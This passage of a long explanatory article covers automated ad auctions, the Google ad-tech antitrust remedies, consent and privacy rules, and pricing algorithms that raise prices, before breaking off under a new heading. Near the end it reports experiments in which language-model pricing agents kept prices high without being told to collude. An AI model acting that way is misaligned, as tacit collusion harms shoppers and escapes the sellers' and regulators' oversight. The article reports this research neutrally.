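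An advertiser can find out whether her advertisements increase sales by withholding them from a random group of people and comparing sales. She doesn't need to understand the software, but she needs enough customers to distinguish the difference from chance. A shop that makes ten sales a week might have to run the test for longer than its owner can wait.

### The controls Google took away and gave back

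Google's Performance Max, which opened to all advertisers in November 2021, extended automation from bids to almost everything else. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, and some text and pictures. Google's software decides who sees the advertisement, what it looks like, and whether it appears in search results, on YouTube, in Gmail, or on other companies' websites. Meta's Advantage+ campaigns work similarly on Facebook and Instagram.

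Advertisers complained that they could not see where their money went, and Google restored some of what they had lost:

| Control | Performance Max at launch | After changes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Set a bid for each search term | No | No |
| Choose how much to spend on each channel | No | No |
| Block unwanted search terms in a campaign | Only by asking Google | Yes, up to 10,000 |
| See results for each channel | No | Yes |

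Advertisers can again inspect and veto the software's choices, but they still can't direct them. This division of labour may be sensible, because a shop owner can tell that "free shoes" is a bad search term to pay for, while the software is better placed to price the other terms. The channel report matters more, because Google earns money on every channel and has its own reasons to prefer some of them. Google supplies both the report and the software, so an owner who doubts the figures needs her own test, such as comparing sales in towns with and without the campaign.

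### Following the money

When advertisers buy space on other companies' sites, several businesses take a fee. In 2020, the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accounting firm PwC tried to trace spending from 15 large advertisers to 12 publishers. They had records of 267 million advertisements but could match only 31 million (12 percent) from buyer to seller. Publishers received 51 percent of what advertisers spent on the matched advertisements. Identifiable fees took 34 percent, and the two organizations could not account for the remaining 15 percent.

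Some or all of the missing money may have been lost track of rather than stolen, since companies kept records in different formats and some fees may have gone by other names. When ISBA and PwC repeated the exercise in 2023, the unexplained part had fallen to 3 percent and publishers received 65 percent. The improvement is encouraging, though the companies that agree to an audit probably don't represent the whole market.

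The Association of National Advertisers, the main American trade body for advertisers, uses a stricter measure. Its 2023 study followed each $1,000 that entered the buying software:

| Where it went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees to buying and selling platforms | $290 |
| Advertisements nobody could see, fake traffic, unmeasurable slots and sites built only to carry advertising | $350 |
| Advertisements a person had a fair chance to see on a genuine site | $360 |

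Publishers therefore received about 71 percent of spending, while the association's widely quoted 36 percent is the share that bought useful advertisements. That share had risen to 43.9 percent by the association's December 2024 benchmark. The share spent on sites built only to carry advertising had dropped from 15 to 6.2 percent, partly because advertisers embarrassed by the first study had blocked those sites. The average campaign in that study ran on 44,000 websites, far more than anyone could have checked by eye.

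Two remedies came out of this work and the scandals before it. Since 2017, publishers have been able to post a public file, called ads.txt, that lists the companies allowed to sell their ad space. When a bid request offers a slot on a newspaper's site, the buyer's software can check the seller against that list. This made it much harder to sell counterfeit space, such as the slots the Financial Times found being sold under its name in 2017. Exchanges later began publishing lists of their own sellers. These registries show who may sell a slot, but not how much each company keeps, and they don't exclude worthless sites that register accurately.

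The other remedy is log-level data, a record of each advertisement with its price, seller and page. With these records from both ends of the chain, an auditor can calculate the fees. But a campaign of 10 million advertisements produces 10 million lines, and someone who read one a second, day and night, would need 116 days. The advertiser therefore has to rely on a second program to check the first. This is still an improvement if the second program comes from a different company that earns nothing from the advertiser's spending. Large advertisers can pay for such a program and negotiate access to the records. A small advertiser, such as a shoe shop, usually can't, though it may benefit when large advertisers drive out a fraudulent seller.

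### Rules that publishers couldn't see

Publishers had a harder problem, because Google owned both DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the ad server that many of them used to pick the winning bid, and AdX, an exchange that competed to fill the same ad space. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally monopolised the markets for both products and unlawfully tied them together. Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, recounts testimony that publishers had to use DFP because only DFP gave them full access, through AdX, to the advertisers in Google's network.

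*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) identifies three policies that strengthened Google's hold. Each cost publishers money in a different way, as some invented prices illustrate.

Under First Look, AdX could buy a slot before other exchanges could bid. DFP often valued those exchanges at the average price they had paid in the past. If a rival had paid $1.50 per thousand impressions on average but would have paid $3 for a particular reader, AdX could take the slot for a little over $1.50.

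Publishers responded with header bidding, in which code on the page requests offers from many exchanges before DFP makes the final choice. Google could then see the best of those offers before AdX bid, an advantage known as Last Look. If the best rival bid was $2.00 per thousand advertisements and an advertiser on AdX would have paid up to $3.00, that advertiser might have bid $2.50 in a sealed auction to be fairly safe. With Last Look, AdX could win with $2.01. The publisher would have received 49 cents less per thousand, or $490 less on a million advertisements.

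A publisher that suspected this could have set a minimum of $2.75 for AdX alone and kept a lower one for the other exchanges. In 2019, Google's Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting higher minimums for AdX than for its rivals. With a $2.75 minimum for all exchanges, the publisher would have lost the $2.00 sale whenever AdX declined to bid. According to Kirkwood, the Justice Department found evidence that Google introduced the rules to undermine header bidding.

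AdX did well because it could see rivals' bids and because Google decided which minimum prices publishers could set, so faster computers would not have reduced these losses. Publishers also paid AdX's fee, which stayed at around 20 percent for years. If competition had halved the fee and advertisers had bid the same amounts, a publisher selling $1,000 of space through AdX would have received $900 instead of $800.

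### A court order instead of a breakup

The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the program in DFP that picks the final winner, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused all three requests. In her opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she wrote that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed". According to Montoya, Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex, noted that the government had not secured a buyer, and considered that AI might threaten the stability of open-web advertising.

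Instead, Brinkema ordered Google to change how it does business. Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the main free software for header bidding, and AdX must send live bids to other companies' ad servers. Google may not bring back First Look or Last Look, and it must drop the Unified Pricing Rules for slots sold by auction. Publishers will be able to take their records to a rival ad server and see data on AdX's bids. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google also agreed during the case to disclose how its auctions work.

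These changes address two of the publishers' main problems. Publishers could leave DFP without losing Google's advertisers, and they would have better evidence of what each exchange paid. Montoya is sceptical because Google keeps the same incentives. She points out that it had repeatedly replaced one unpopular policy with another that also favoured its own business, and that the judge rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. The order would last six years rather than the 15 the government wanted. A monitor and a technical committee would have to spot any new version of Last Look inside a program that chooses in milliseconds. A sale would have made that job easier, because an independent ad server would have had less reason to favour AdX.

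The case for a breakup is that it would have removed one strong reason to cheat, so less would have depended on the monitor. But an independent exchange would still have earned more by charging a higher fee, and publishers would still have needed software to compare offers.

The order also covers only part of the market. According to *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026), it excludes advertisements in mobile apps, streaming services, search results and social media, as well as DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. The order is not final either. The two sides filed a 41-page draft marking their disagreements on 2 October 2026, and Brinkema had not signed it four days later. The government wants AdX opened to rivals within six months, while Google wants 12. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The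 department may still appeal the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

### Brussels has not decided

The European case covers much of the same conduct but goes further on the tools that advertisers use. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025) announced on 5 September 2025 that Google had abused its dominance in publisher ad servers and in tools for buying open-web advertising. DFP gave AdX advance notice of the rival bid it had to beat. Google Ads, the buying tool, mostly avoided competing exchanges, so those exchanges had fewer bids to offer publishers. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the American court did not find the advertisers' tools unlawful.

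The Commission's preliminary view was that only a sale of part of the business would end Google's conflicts of interest, but it let Google propose a remedy first. Tamsut's *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case* (2025) reported that Google called the fine unjustified and said it would appeal. According to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026), Google sent its proposal in November 2025, and the following March the Commission gave itself more time to study it. In September 2026 the Commission still had no timetable for a decision.

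European law allows the Commission to order a sale only if no other remedy would work as well, or if any equally effective remedy would burden the company more. Google can now point to the American order as an alternative, though the Commission could reply that the order has not yet been shown to work.

In the meantime, publishers in Europe can sue for damages in national courts, which must accept the Commission's decision as proof that the conduct took place and was illegal. They would still have to show how much they lost, which is difficult because it depends on how the auctions would have gone without that conduct.

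### Readers in the auction

The reader of the hiking article takes no part in the auction, but the bid request describes her to every company that receives it. If an exchange sends the request to 50 buyers, only one wins and pays for the slot, but the other 49 also learn that someone with her browser, in her town, was reading about hiking at that moment.

In 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated that such auctions broadcast information about the average American internet user 747 times a day, and about the average European 376 times. The figures are old, and the council campaigns against the practice. Exchanges' contracts usually limit what losing bidders may do with the data, but little in the technology stops them from keeping it.

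In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the data broker Mobilewalla of collecting location data from auctions it did not intend to win and selling what it learned. The settlement bars the company from keeping auction data for purposes other than bidding. This rule is useful because it protects people even if they never find out about the auction, but a regulator has to catch the company first.

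European law relies more heavily on consent. When the reader clicks "accept" on a pop-up, software records which purposes and companies she has agreed to in a short string of characters, which is sent with the bid request. IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's European association, designed the system. The pop-up may list several hundred companies. If it lists 800 and she spends ten seconds on each, she will need more than two hours to review them all.

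The Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in February 2022 for breaches of privacy law. The case depended partly on whether the string was personal data. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice held that the string was personal data if someone could reasonably link it to a person, for instance through a device's internet address. The court also held that IAB Europe could share legal responsibility for how members recorded people's choices, but not automatically for what companies later did with the data. In May 2025, a Belgian appeal court annulled the original decision on procedural grounds but reached much the same conclusions and kept the fine.

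The rulings make somebody accountable for the consent system, but people's consent is no better informed and the auctions continue. A more practical approach is to let people choose once and have their browser repeat the choice. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to sell or share a person's data. The reader needs two minutes to find the setting, instead of two hours for each pop-up. She still can't see whether 50 companies respect it, so the rule depends on regulators checking.

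### A job advertisement that reached fewer women

An auction can also disadvantage people by not showing them an advertisement. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. The advertiser wanted both men and women to see it, but over 20 percent more men than women did.

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that fewer women than men saw the advertisement because women's views cost more. Shops and consumer brands bid heavily for the attention of women, especially younger ones, because they make many household purchases. Software that looks for the cheapest views therefore finds more of them among men. The software had not simply learned that women were less interested, since women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it. The gap also did not follow differences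 between countries in how many women had jobs.

Suppose showing a job ad a thousand times costs $5 for women and $4 for men. An employer who split $100 equally between the two groups would reach 10,000 women and 12,500 men. Software that bought the cheapest showings first would show the ad to women only after it had run out of men to show it to.

Nobody in this account meant to discriminate. The employer set a neutral goal, the software saved it money, and the rival bidder, a cosmetics company, only wanted customers. The women who missed the advertisement could not complain because they didn't know it existed. Lambrecht and Tucker did not vary the price experimentally, so their explanation relies on separate evidence about what advertisers pay. Muhammad Ali and colleagues later found in an experiment that Facebook's predictions about who would respond could also skew the audience, so price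 is not the only possible cause.

Transparency would do little to help the women, and US law generally prevents an employer from running a second campaign for women alone. A rule about the outcome is more promising. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to measure who saw housing advertisements and adjust their delivery so that the audience more closely matched the people the advertiser had chosen. It later extended the system to job and credit advertisements. The adjustment happens inside the auction, where no person could make it, but outsiders can check the totals afterward.

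### Selling the slot before the page loads

Speed bumps and longer batches would be poor remedies here. Adding a second to each auction would make the reader wait longer for the page without changing the bids from the buyers' programs. Holding an auction every five minutes would be useless because the reader would leave before it ended, whereas an unsold share is still available five minutes later.

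People can take back some control by selling advertising space before a reader arrives. A boot maker might agree in advance to pay $5 per thousand views for every banner on a newspaper's hiking pages in May. Staff on both sides have days to negotiate the price, and the boot maker knows where its advertisements will appear. The newspaper's software still places each advertisement, but it doesn't have to calculate a bid. Because this contextual advertising is matched to the subject of the page, no exchange has to send data about the reader to dozens of companies.

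How much publishers would earn this way is disputed. In a 2019 experiment, Google switched off tracking cookies for a random group of readers on 500 large publishers' sites, and the average publisher's revenue from those readers fell by 52 percent. But advertisers could move their money to the other readers, whom they could still track. They would have fewer alternatives if nobody could be tracked. The same year, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a cookie raised one American media company's revenue by only about 4 percent per advertisement.

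The Dutch public broadcaster NPO gave up tracking altogether. In January 2020, the first month without it, its online advertising revenue was more than 60 percent higher than a year earlier. NPO had a large audience and its own sales organisation, which let it avoid many of the usual fees, and it had improved its contextual system at the same time. Its experience is good evidence that a well-known publisher can manage without tracking, but not that a hobbyist's hiking blog can. A blog that earns $40 a month can't pay anyone to negotiate with a boot maker, and a small shop can't buy a month of a newspaper's banners. Automated auctions let both into a market they could not have entered through a sales department.

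### Agents that buy advertising

AI agents might make direct deals cheap enough for small businesses. In October 2025, a group of advertising technology companies including Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3 introduced the Ad Context Protocol, a common format for deals between buyers' and sellers' agents. An advertiser might ask her agent in ordinary language for $500 of advertising to hikers in Scotland. The agent queries publishers' agents for available packages, compares them and places an order. The protocol allows a deal to wait for a person's approval. There is time for this because the agents are buying next month's space rather than a slot on a page that is already loading.

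The following month, the IAB Tech Lab, which writes the technical standards for ad auctions, published a different kind of proposal, the Agentic RTB Framework. It lets a company run its program inside an exchange's or a buying platform's own computers, much as trading firms keep servers in a stock exchange's data centre. The program can suggest changes to a bid request or a bid, and the host decides whether to accept them. The Tech Lab says this could cut delays by up to 80 percent. The time saved would let more programs take part in each auction, but the auctions would still be too fast for a person to follow.

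The slower protocol therefore gives people more of a say. A buyer can read a proposed deal for 100,000 showings on three hiking sites at $5 per thousand, and refuse it if one of the sites looks dubious. At $500, the deal is worth a few minutes of her time, unlike a 0.4-cent slot. But she still can't tell which offers her agent left out. If the agent's supplier also owns an exchange, or takes a commission from some of the publishers, she has the same problem DFP's customers had with AdX.

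## Sellers and shoppers facing pricing algorithms

Unlike a reader, who can't stop an advertising auction, a shopper can always refuse a price and leave. This protects her less if every other shop she could go to uses software that tracks competitors' prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a count of over 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021. Prices may rise because one seller can reprice faster than its rivals, because several programs learn not to undercut one another, or because competing sellers use the same program's price recommendations.

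### One fast seller and one slow one

Brown and MacKay (2023) showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* how a difference in how fast sellers can change their prices can raise prices without collusion. Suppose two online pharmacies sell the same allergy tablets, which cost them $10 a packet. At equal prices each sells 100 packets a week, and a seller gains ten customers for every dollar it undercuts the other. If both set their prices on Sunday and leave them for the week, each charges $20 and makes a $1,000 profit.

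Now one pharmacy installs a program that checks the other's price every hour and sets the most profitable price in response, which is $10 plus half the other's price. Before, if the weekly seller had raised its price to $25, its rival would have stayed at $20, leaving the weekly seller with 50 customers and a lower profit of $750. With the program, the rival's price rises to $22.50, so the weekly seller keeps 75 customers and earns $1,125. It also has little reason to cut its price again, because if it drops to $21, the program drops to $20.50 and the weekly seller earns only $1,045.

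| When the faster seller can react | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next Sunday | $20 | $20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Halfway through the week | $22 | $21 | $1,080 | $1,210 |
| Almost at once | $25 | $22.50 | $1,125 | $1,562.50 |

The faster seller undercuts its rival, as competitors are supposed to, yet the average packet now costs $23.44. The slower seller has lost a quarter of its customers but earns more than before. If the faster seller can react halfway through the week, the slower one would pay up to $80 a week to stay slow, because matching its rival's speed would bring both prices back to $20.

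Two fast sellers can keep prices up if each ties its price to the other's. Suppose each program starts at $25 and matches a third of any change in its rival's price, so it charges $24 if the rival charges $22. Neither seller can gain by leaving $25, and each earns $1,500. The rule does not use past prices and contains no threats, so an investigator would struggle to tell it from ordinary competition. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law cannot solve a problem that arises even when firms do not collude.

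Large retailers differ in how often they can change prices. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the five could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly, just after midnight on Sunday. After one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed theirs for the same product 13 and 34 percent more often than usual over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

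In a 2021 draft, Brown and MacKay estimated that prices were 5.2 percent higher on average, or about a dollar on a $20 packet, than if all five retailers had set them at the same moment. They calculated the increase from a model of shoppers' choices rather than observing it. The same model implies that the weekly retailers would still charge about a third more than the fastest one if everyone repriced together, so most of the observed price gap between the retailers seems to have another cause, such as customers who don't shop around.

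Melbourne's petrol stations provide a better test, because one seller suddenly became slower to see its rivals' prices. The big fuel retailers subscribed to a service that showed them one another's prices, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Australia's competition regulator suspected that the service helped them collude, and in a 2015 settlement the largest retailer, Coles, gave it up for five years. Its rivals kept their subscriptions, and the service sent people to record Coles's prices once a day.

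Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition weakened. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), Coles changed its prices less often and set them higher. Its margin rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre and its rivals' by 3.4 cents, or A$2.95 and A$1.70 on a 50-litre tank. Coles lost a third of its market share, but its daily profit rose by 4 percent, while its rivals' rose by 38 to 77 percent. As in the example of the two pharmacies, the slower seller lost customers but not money, and the public paid for the sellers' gains through higher prices.

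### Programs that learn not to undercut

Programs can also arrive at high prices by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action in each situation and raises the score when the action leads to good results over time. They learned to charge more than the competitive price even though they could not communicate with one another. If one program cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high ones.

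This kind of defence works better when it is faster. In the pharmacy example, a seller that cuts its price from $25 to $22.50 earns $1,562.50 a week instead of $1,500 until its rival responds. The cut gains the seller $62.50 if the rival takes a week to respond, but only 37 cents if the rival takes an hour, and 37 cents is hardly worth a price war that would bring both sellers back to $1,000 a week.

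The main evidence from real shops comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by team members Clark and Ershov (2023), explains the method. The team looked for sudden changes in four behaviors: how often a station reprices, how fast it responds to competitors, how strongly it reacts to oil prices, and how strongly it reacts to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

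Well-run stations might both buy software and earn higher margins, so simply comparing stations with and without it could mislead. The team instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters' decisions don't depend on one manager's skill.

| Stations | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up about 15% |
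| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where only some adopted | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, where all adopted | Up almost 40% |

Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, though they should have if it had simply been better at predicting demand. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs learned to keep prices up rather than being programmed to do so. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase.

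The average effect depends on how researchers identify adopters. In the draft, which used three signs of adoption instead of four, about 30 percent of stations counted as adopters and the average increase was 9 percent. The contrast between markets where every station adopted and other markets is more reliable, because it appears in both versions. Neither version can show whether competing stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov want regulators to find out, because two programs that learn separately may call for different remedies than one program that recommends prices to both competitors.

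The German results also don't fit well with the model of unequal speed, which predicts higher prices when only one of two stations adopts pricing software. This may be because German stations without the software could look up their rivals' current prices in the public database, so they were never as far behind as Coles was.

### Landlords who share a program

Many competing landlords are known to have used the same software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents. Tenants sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, and that its software used that information to push up rents across competing buildings.

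Suppose a landlord lets 95 of her 100 apartments at $1,500 a month. If she raises the rent to $1,600 and her neighbours do the same, she may still let 90 and collect $1,500 more a month. If her neighbours stay at $1,500, she may let only 80 and collect $14,500 less. The increase is much safer if she trusts that the same program is advising her neighbours to raise their rents too.

The defendants deny wrongdoing. Harrington (2024) recounts RealPage's argument that many owners used to set rents by simple rules of thumb, so better calculations could have raised their profits without weakening competition. Fisher (2025) cites some evidence that the software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can mean lower rents in a downturn. Under a test Harrington proposes, the average rent that adopters charge should rise with the number of users if landlords coordinated, but should not depend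 on that number if they adopted the software independently.

The best-known research supports part of each side's case. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than other buildings did. They also estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024, White House economists put the average cost at $70 a month. Both figures are uncertain because they come from models of how landlords would otherwise have competed. Still, $300 to $840 a year would matter far more to a tenant than latency arbitrage does to a small saver.

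A federal court has approved settlements with the tenants, Strupp reports. The fund holds $359,925,000 and covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site. If five million households shared it equally, each would get $72 before legal fees, about one to three months of the overcharge implied by the two estimates. Landlords have also settled with governments. A Blackstone subsidiary agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two other landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia $9.3 million (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

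RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, agreeing to stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents and to train its models on private data only if it is at least a year old. Because the defendants settled, no court in these cases has decided whether the software raised rents unlawfully.

### Sellers who reprice by hand

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, Amazon gives one of them the Buy Box, the offer a shopper gets if she simply clicks to buy. In a 2016 study of 1,641 popular products, Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson identified over 500 sellers that probably used pricing algorithms. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, even when they did not have the lowest price. That doesn't prove the software was the reason, since Amazon also considers things like delivery and customer ratings, and successful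 sellers may be more likely to buy software.

In a 2024 study of Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, Philip Hanspach, Geza Sapi and Marcel Wieting found that sellers using pricing algorithms could raise or lower the price of the most prominent offer. Prices were especially high when two such sellers competed.

A seller with 200 products who spends 30 seconds checking each one needs 100 minutes to get through the list. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) mentions a supplier whose basic software updates prices hourly and whose premium version reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. A small seller can therefore buy faster pricing software, but a competitor can buy a version that is faster still. The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Amazon can detect price changes on thousands of popular products almost anywhere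 online within hours, and that it responds automatically.

Brown and MacKay's model also shows how a fast seller can push a slow one into charging more. If the slow seller cuts its price, the fast seller's program undercuts it so quickly that the cut brings in few extra customers. Even a slow seller that doesn't know about the program and looks only at its own sales will conclude that its customers don't care much about price. In some versions of the model, shoppers end up worse off than if the two sellers had openly colluded.

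Whether sellers suffer from changing prices slowly depends on how customers choose where to buy. A pharmacy or petrol station with loyal customers may do quite well by being slow, but a marketplace seller without the Buy Box may sell almost nothing, however high prices have risen.

### What a shopper can still do

A shopper who compares prices on Monday and buys on Wednesday may be relying on outdated prices. On an average day, the fastest retailer in the allergy-drug study changed the prices of 37 percent of its products. But a shopper can check five websites in ten minutes, and most prices won't change in that time. She can also do well by always buying from the fastest retailer without comparing prices, since it was usually the cheapest.

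The shopper's larger problem is that comparing prices may no longer push them down. A shop normally cuts its price to win customers from its rivals. If its rivals' pricing programs match the cut within the hour, the shop wins hardly any customers, so it may not bother. The shopper has plenty of time to act and can still walk away, but no shop has much reason to offer her a better deal.

Public price data can help if people use it. Germany's fuel database supplies prices to apps that show drivers the cheapest station nearby, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites a study that found this made the market more competitive. In Melbourne, the 2015 settlement also opened fuel prices to apps, but few drivers used the apps and the change had no significant effect. Clark and Ershov point out that public prices also let sellers' programs track rivals' prices.

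Comparing prices is even harder when shoppers see different prices for the same item. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which over 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. Prices varied between volunteers for about three-quarters of the items, even from the same shop at the same time, with gaps of up to 23 percent. Shoppers had no way to tell whether their prices were random or targeted at them. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended its price tests that month.

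Personalized prices might be worse for shoppers if competing shops use the same program. Suppose two shops each use a program to guess which customers would pay $30, and offer everyone else $20. If each program picks half the customers and their guesses are unrelated, a quarter of customers face $30 at both shops, compared with half if the programs are identical. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) uses a two-firm model to examine whether the firms might accept less accurate predictions to match each other's.

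Yet tailored prices can also be lower. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran a pricing experiment with a recruitment website's business customers and found that most would pay less under tailored prices than under a single price. Customers as a group would still lose, because those who paid more would lose more than the others gained.

A ban on fast price changes could also eliminate other benefits of automation. According to the 2021 draft, the highest prices at German stations with no local competitor fell after adoption. Robert Sanders estimated in a 2024 study that grocers could cut food waste by 21 percent by adjusting prices as food approached its expiry date. If a shop marks a yogurt down from $2 to $1 on its last evening, the shopper saves a dollar and the shop earns a dollar from food it would otherwise have thrown away. The program that sets this discount responds to the yogurt's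 age, whereas the programs that caused trouble in the fuel and pharmacy examples responded to rivals' prices.

### Could programs learn this in a real shop?

Sceptics object that programs in simulations learn far too slowly to matter. Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years, during which costs, products and competitors would have changed. Most simulations also assume that sellers change prices at the same time, which is unlikely in practice. Outside the laboratory, the evidence for learned coordination rests heavily on one study of German petrol stations, in which researchers had to guess which stations used the software.

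Different learning methods also lead to different prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard methods in a market where two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one got every customer. They paired each method with itself and with each of the others, and prices ended up at or near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. But one method kept prices close to the maximum when it was paired with itself.

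The objection about time also applies to this reassuring result. Programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices. At one round an hour, that is between 11 and 1,100 years, during which shoppers would pay too much. Pairs of programs that also learned from their rival's price needed at most 10,000 rounds, or about 14 months.

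Clark and Ershov note that commercial pricing software trains on past prices and sales before it sets new ones, so real programs may not have to learn from scratch. A rule that undercuts a slower rival needs no learning at all. In simulations for a later version of their 2025 paper, Brown and MacKay found that a rival learning by trial and error against such a rule quickly ends up at the high price.

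Language models, the technology behind chatbots, weaken the objection further because they can reason about a rival from the first round. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues on whether such models would reach high prices without being told to collude. Bichler and colleagues report that models in a setup based on that work kept prices high, even when the goods were identical and undercutting would have won every customer.

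Small changes in the setup altered the result. Models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. Competition drove prices down when the models saw only a summary and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, a range from which the program drew prices. In mixed pairs, one model sometimes held its price high while the other sold just below it, much like the two pharmacies. An inspector who read only the model's instructions could therefore miss the cause of a high price, which might be what the seller let the model see and how often it could act.

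## Rules that restrict automated price changes

Governments can slow pricing software directly by limiting how often sellers may change their prices. They have tried this mainly at filling stations, where the rules fix prices, or at least prevent increases, for up to 24 hours. Speed bumps on stock exchanges, by comparison, last a small fraction of a second. The longer delay gives drivers time to compare stations, but stations can also use it to study one another.

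### One price a day in Perth

Western Australia has had the strictest of these rules, FuelWatch, since January 2001. Each station it covers must send the state its prices for the next day by 2 p.m. The state publishes them that afternoon, and the station must keep them fixed for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Drivers can check the website in the evening to decide whether to fill up that night or wait until morning.

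FuelWatch affects sellers much as a batch auction affects traders. Every station commits to a price before it sees what its rivals will charge that day, so a program that can react within a second has no speed advantage over an owner who takes half an hour to choose a price by hand. In the earlier example of the two pharmacies, a rule like this would bring prices back to $20 from the $25 and $22.50 that unequal speed produced.

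In the first evaluation, in 2007, Australia's competition regulator compared Perth with the big eastern cities, which had no such rule. It found that Perth's margins had fallen by about 1.9 cents a litre relative to theirs, or 95 cents on a 50-litre tank. The comparison accounts for changes in the oil price but not for anything else that happened only in Perth.

*Learning to Coordinate* (2019), by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, examined 15 years of prices from every station in the city. It found that the biggest retailers, led by BP, later moved the whole market to a new pattern over about three years. Prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by two cents a day until the next jump. Margins rose as the pattern took hold.

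A fixed day for price increases and a fixed daily cut are very useful to sellers, as an invented example shows. Suppose fuel costs every station 130 cents a litre, and competition has pushed the price down to 134. All the stations would like to charge 148, but under FuelWatch the first to raise its price must stay at 148 for a day while the others sell at 134. If they all expect a jump on Thursday, none has to go first. With cuts of two cents a day, the price then falls from 148 on Thursday to 136 the following Wednesday and averages 142. A station that knows its rivals will cut by two cents also has less reason to cut by five to be safe.

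BP could teach its rivals this pattern through its own prices, without contacting them. The published data included the next day's price at every other station, so BP could tell at once which rivals had followed.

Byrne and de Roos were studying how firms learn to coordinate, not how FuelWatch affected prices, and they had no comparison city. The rule had been in force for years before the pattern emerged, and margins also rose in other large Australian cities during the 2010s, so FuelWatch can't be the whole explanation. In one respect it should even have made coordination harder, because a station that undercuts its rivals keeps the extra customers for a full day. In the pharmacy example, undercutting gains the seller about $9 if its rival takes a day to respond and 37 cents if the rival takes an hour. The fuel retailers coordinated anyway, which is a strong reason not to assume that slower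 price changes make a market more competitive.

Drivers could use the pattern too, by filling up on Wednesdays. But many people need a reason to start looking up prices. In a later study, Byrne and de Roos found that a temporary price war in Perth led to a lasting increase in use of the FuelWatch website.

### Up once a day, down at any time

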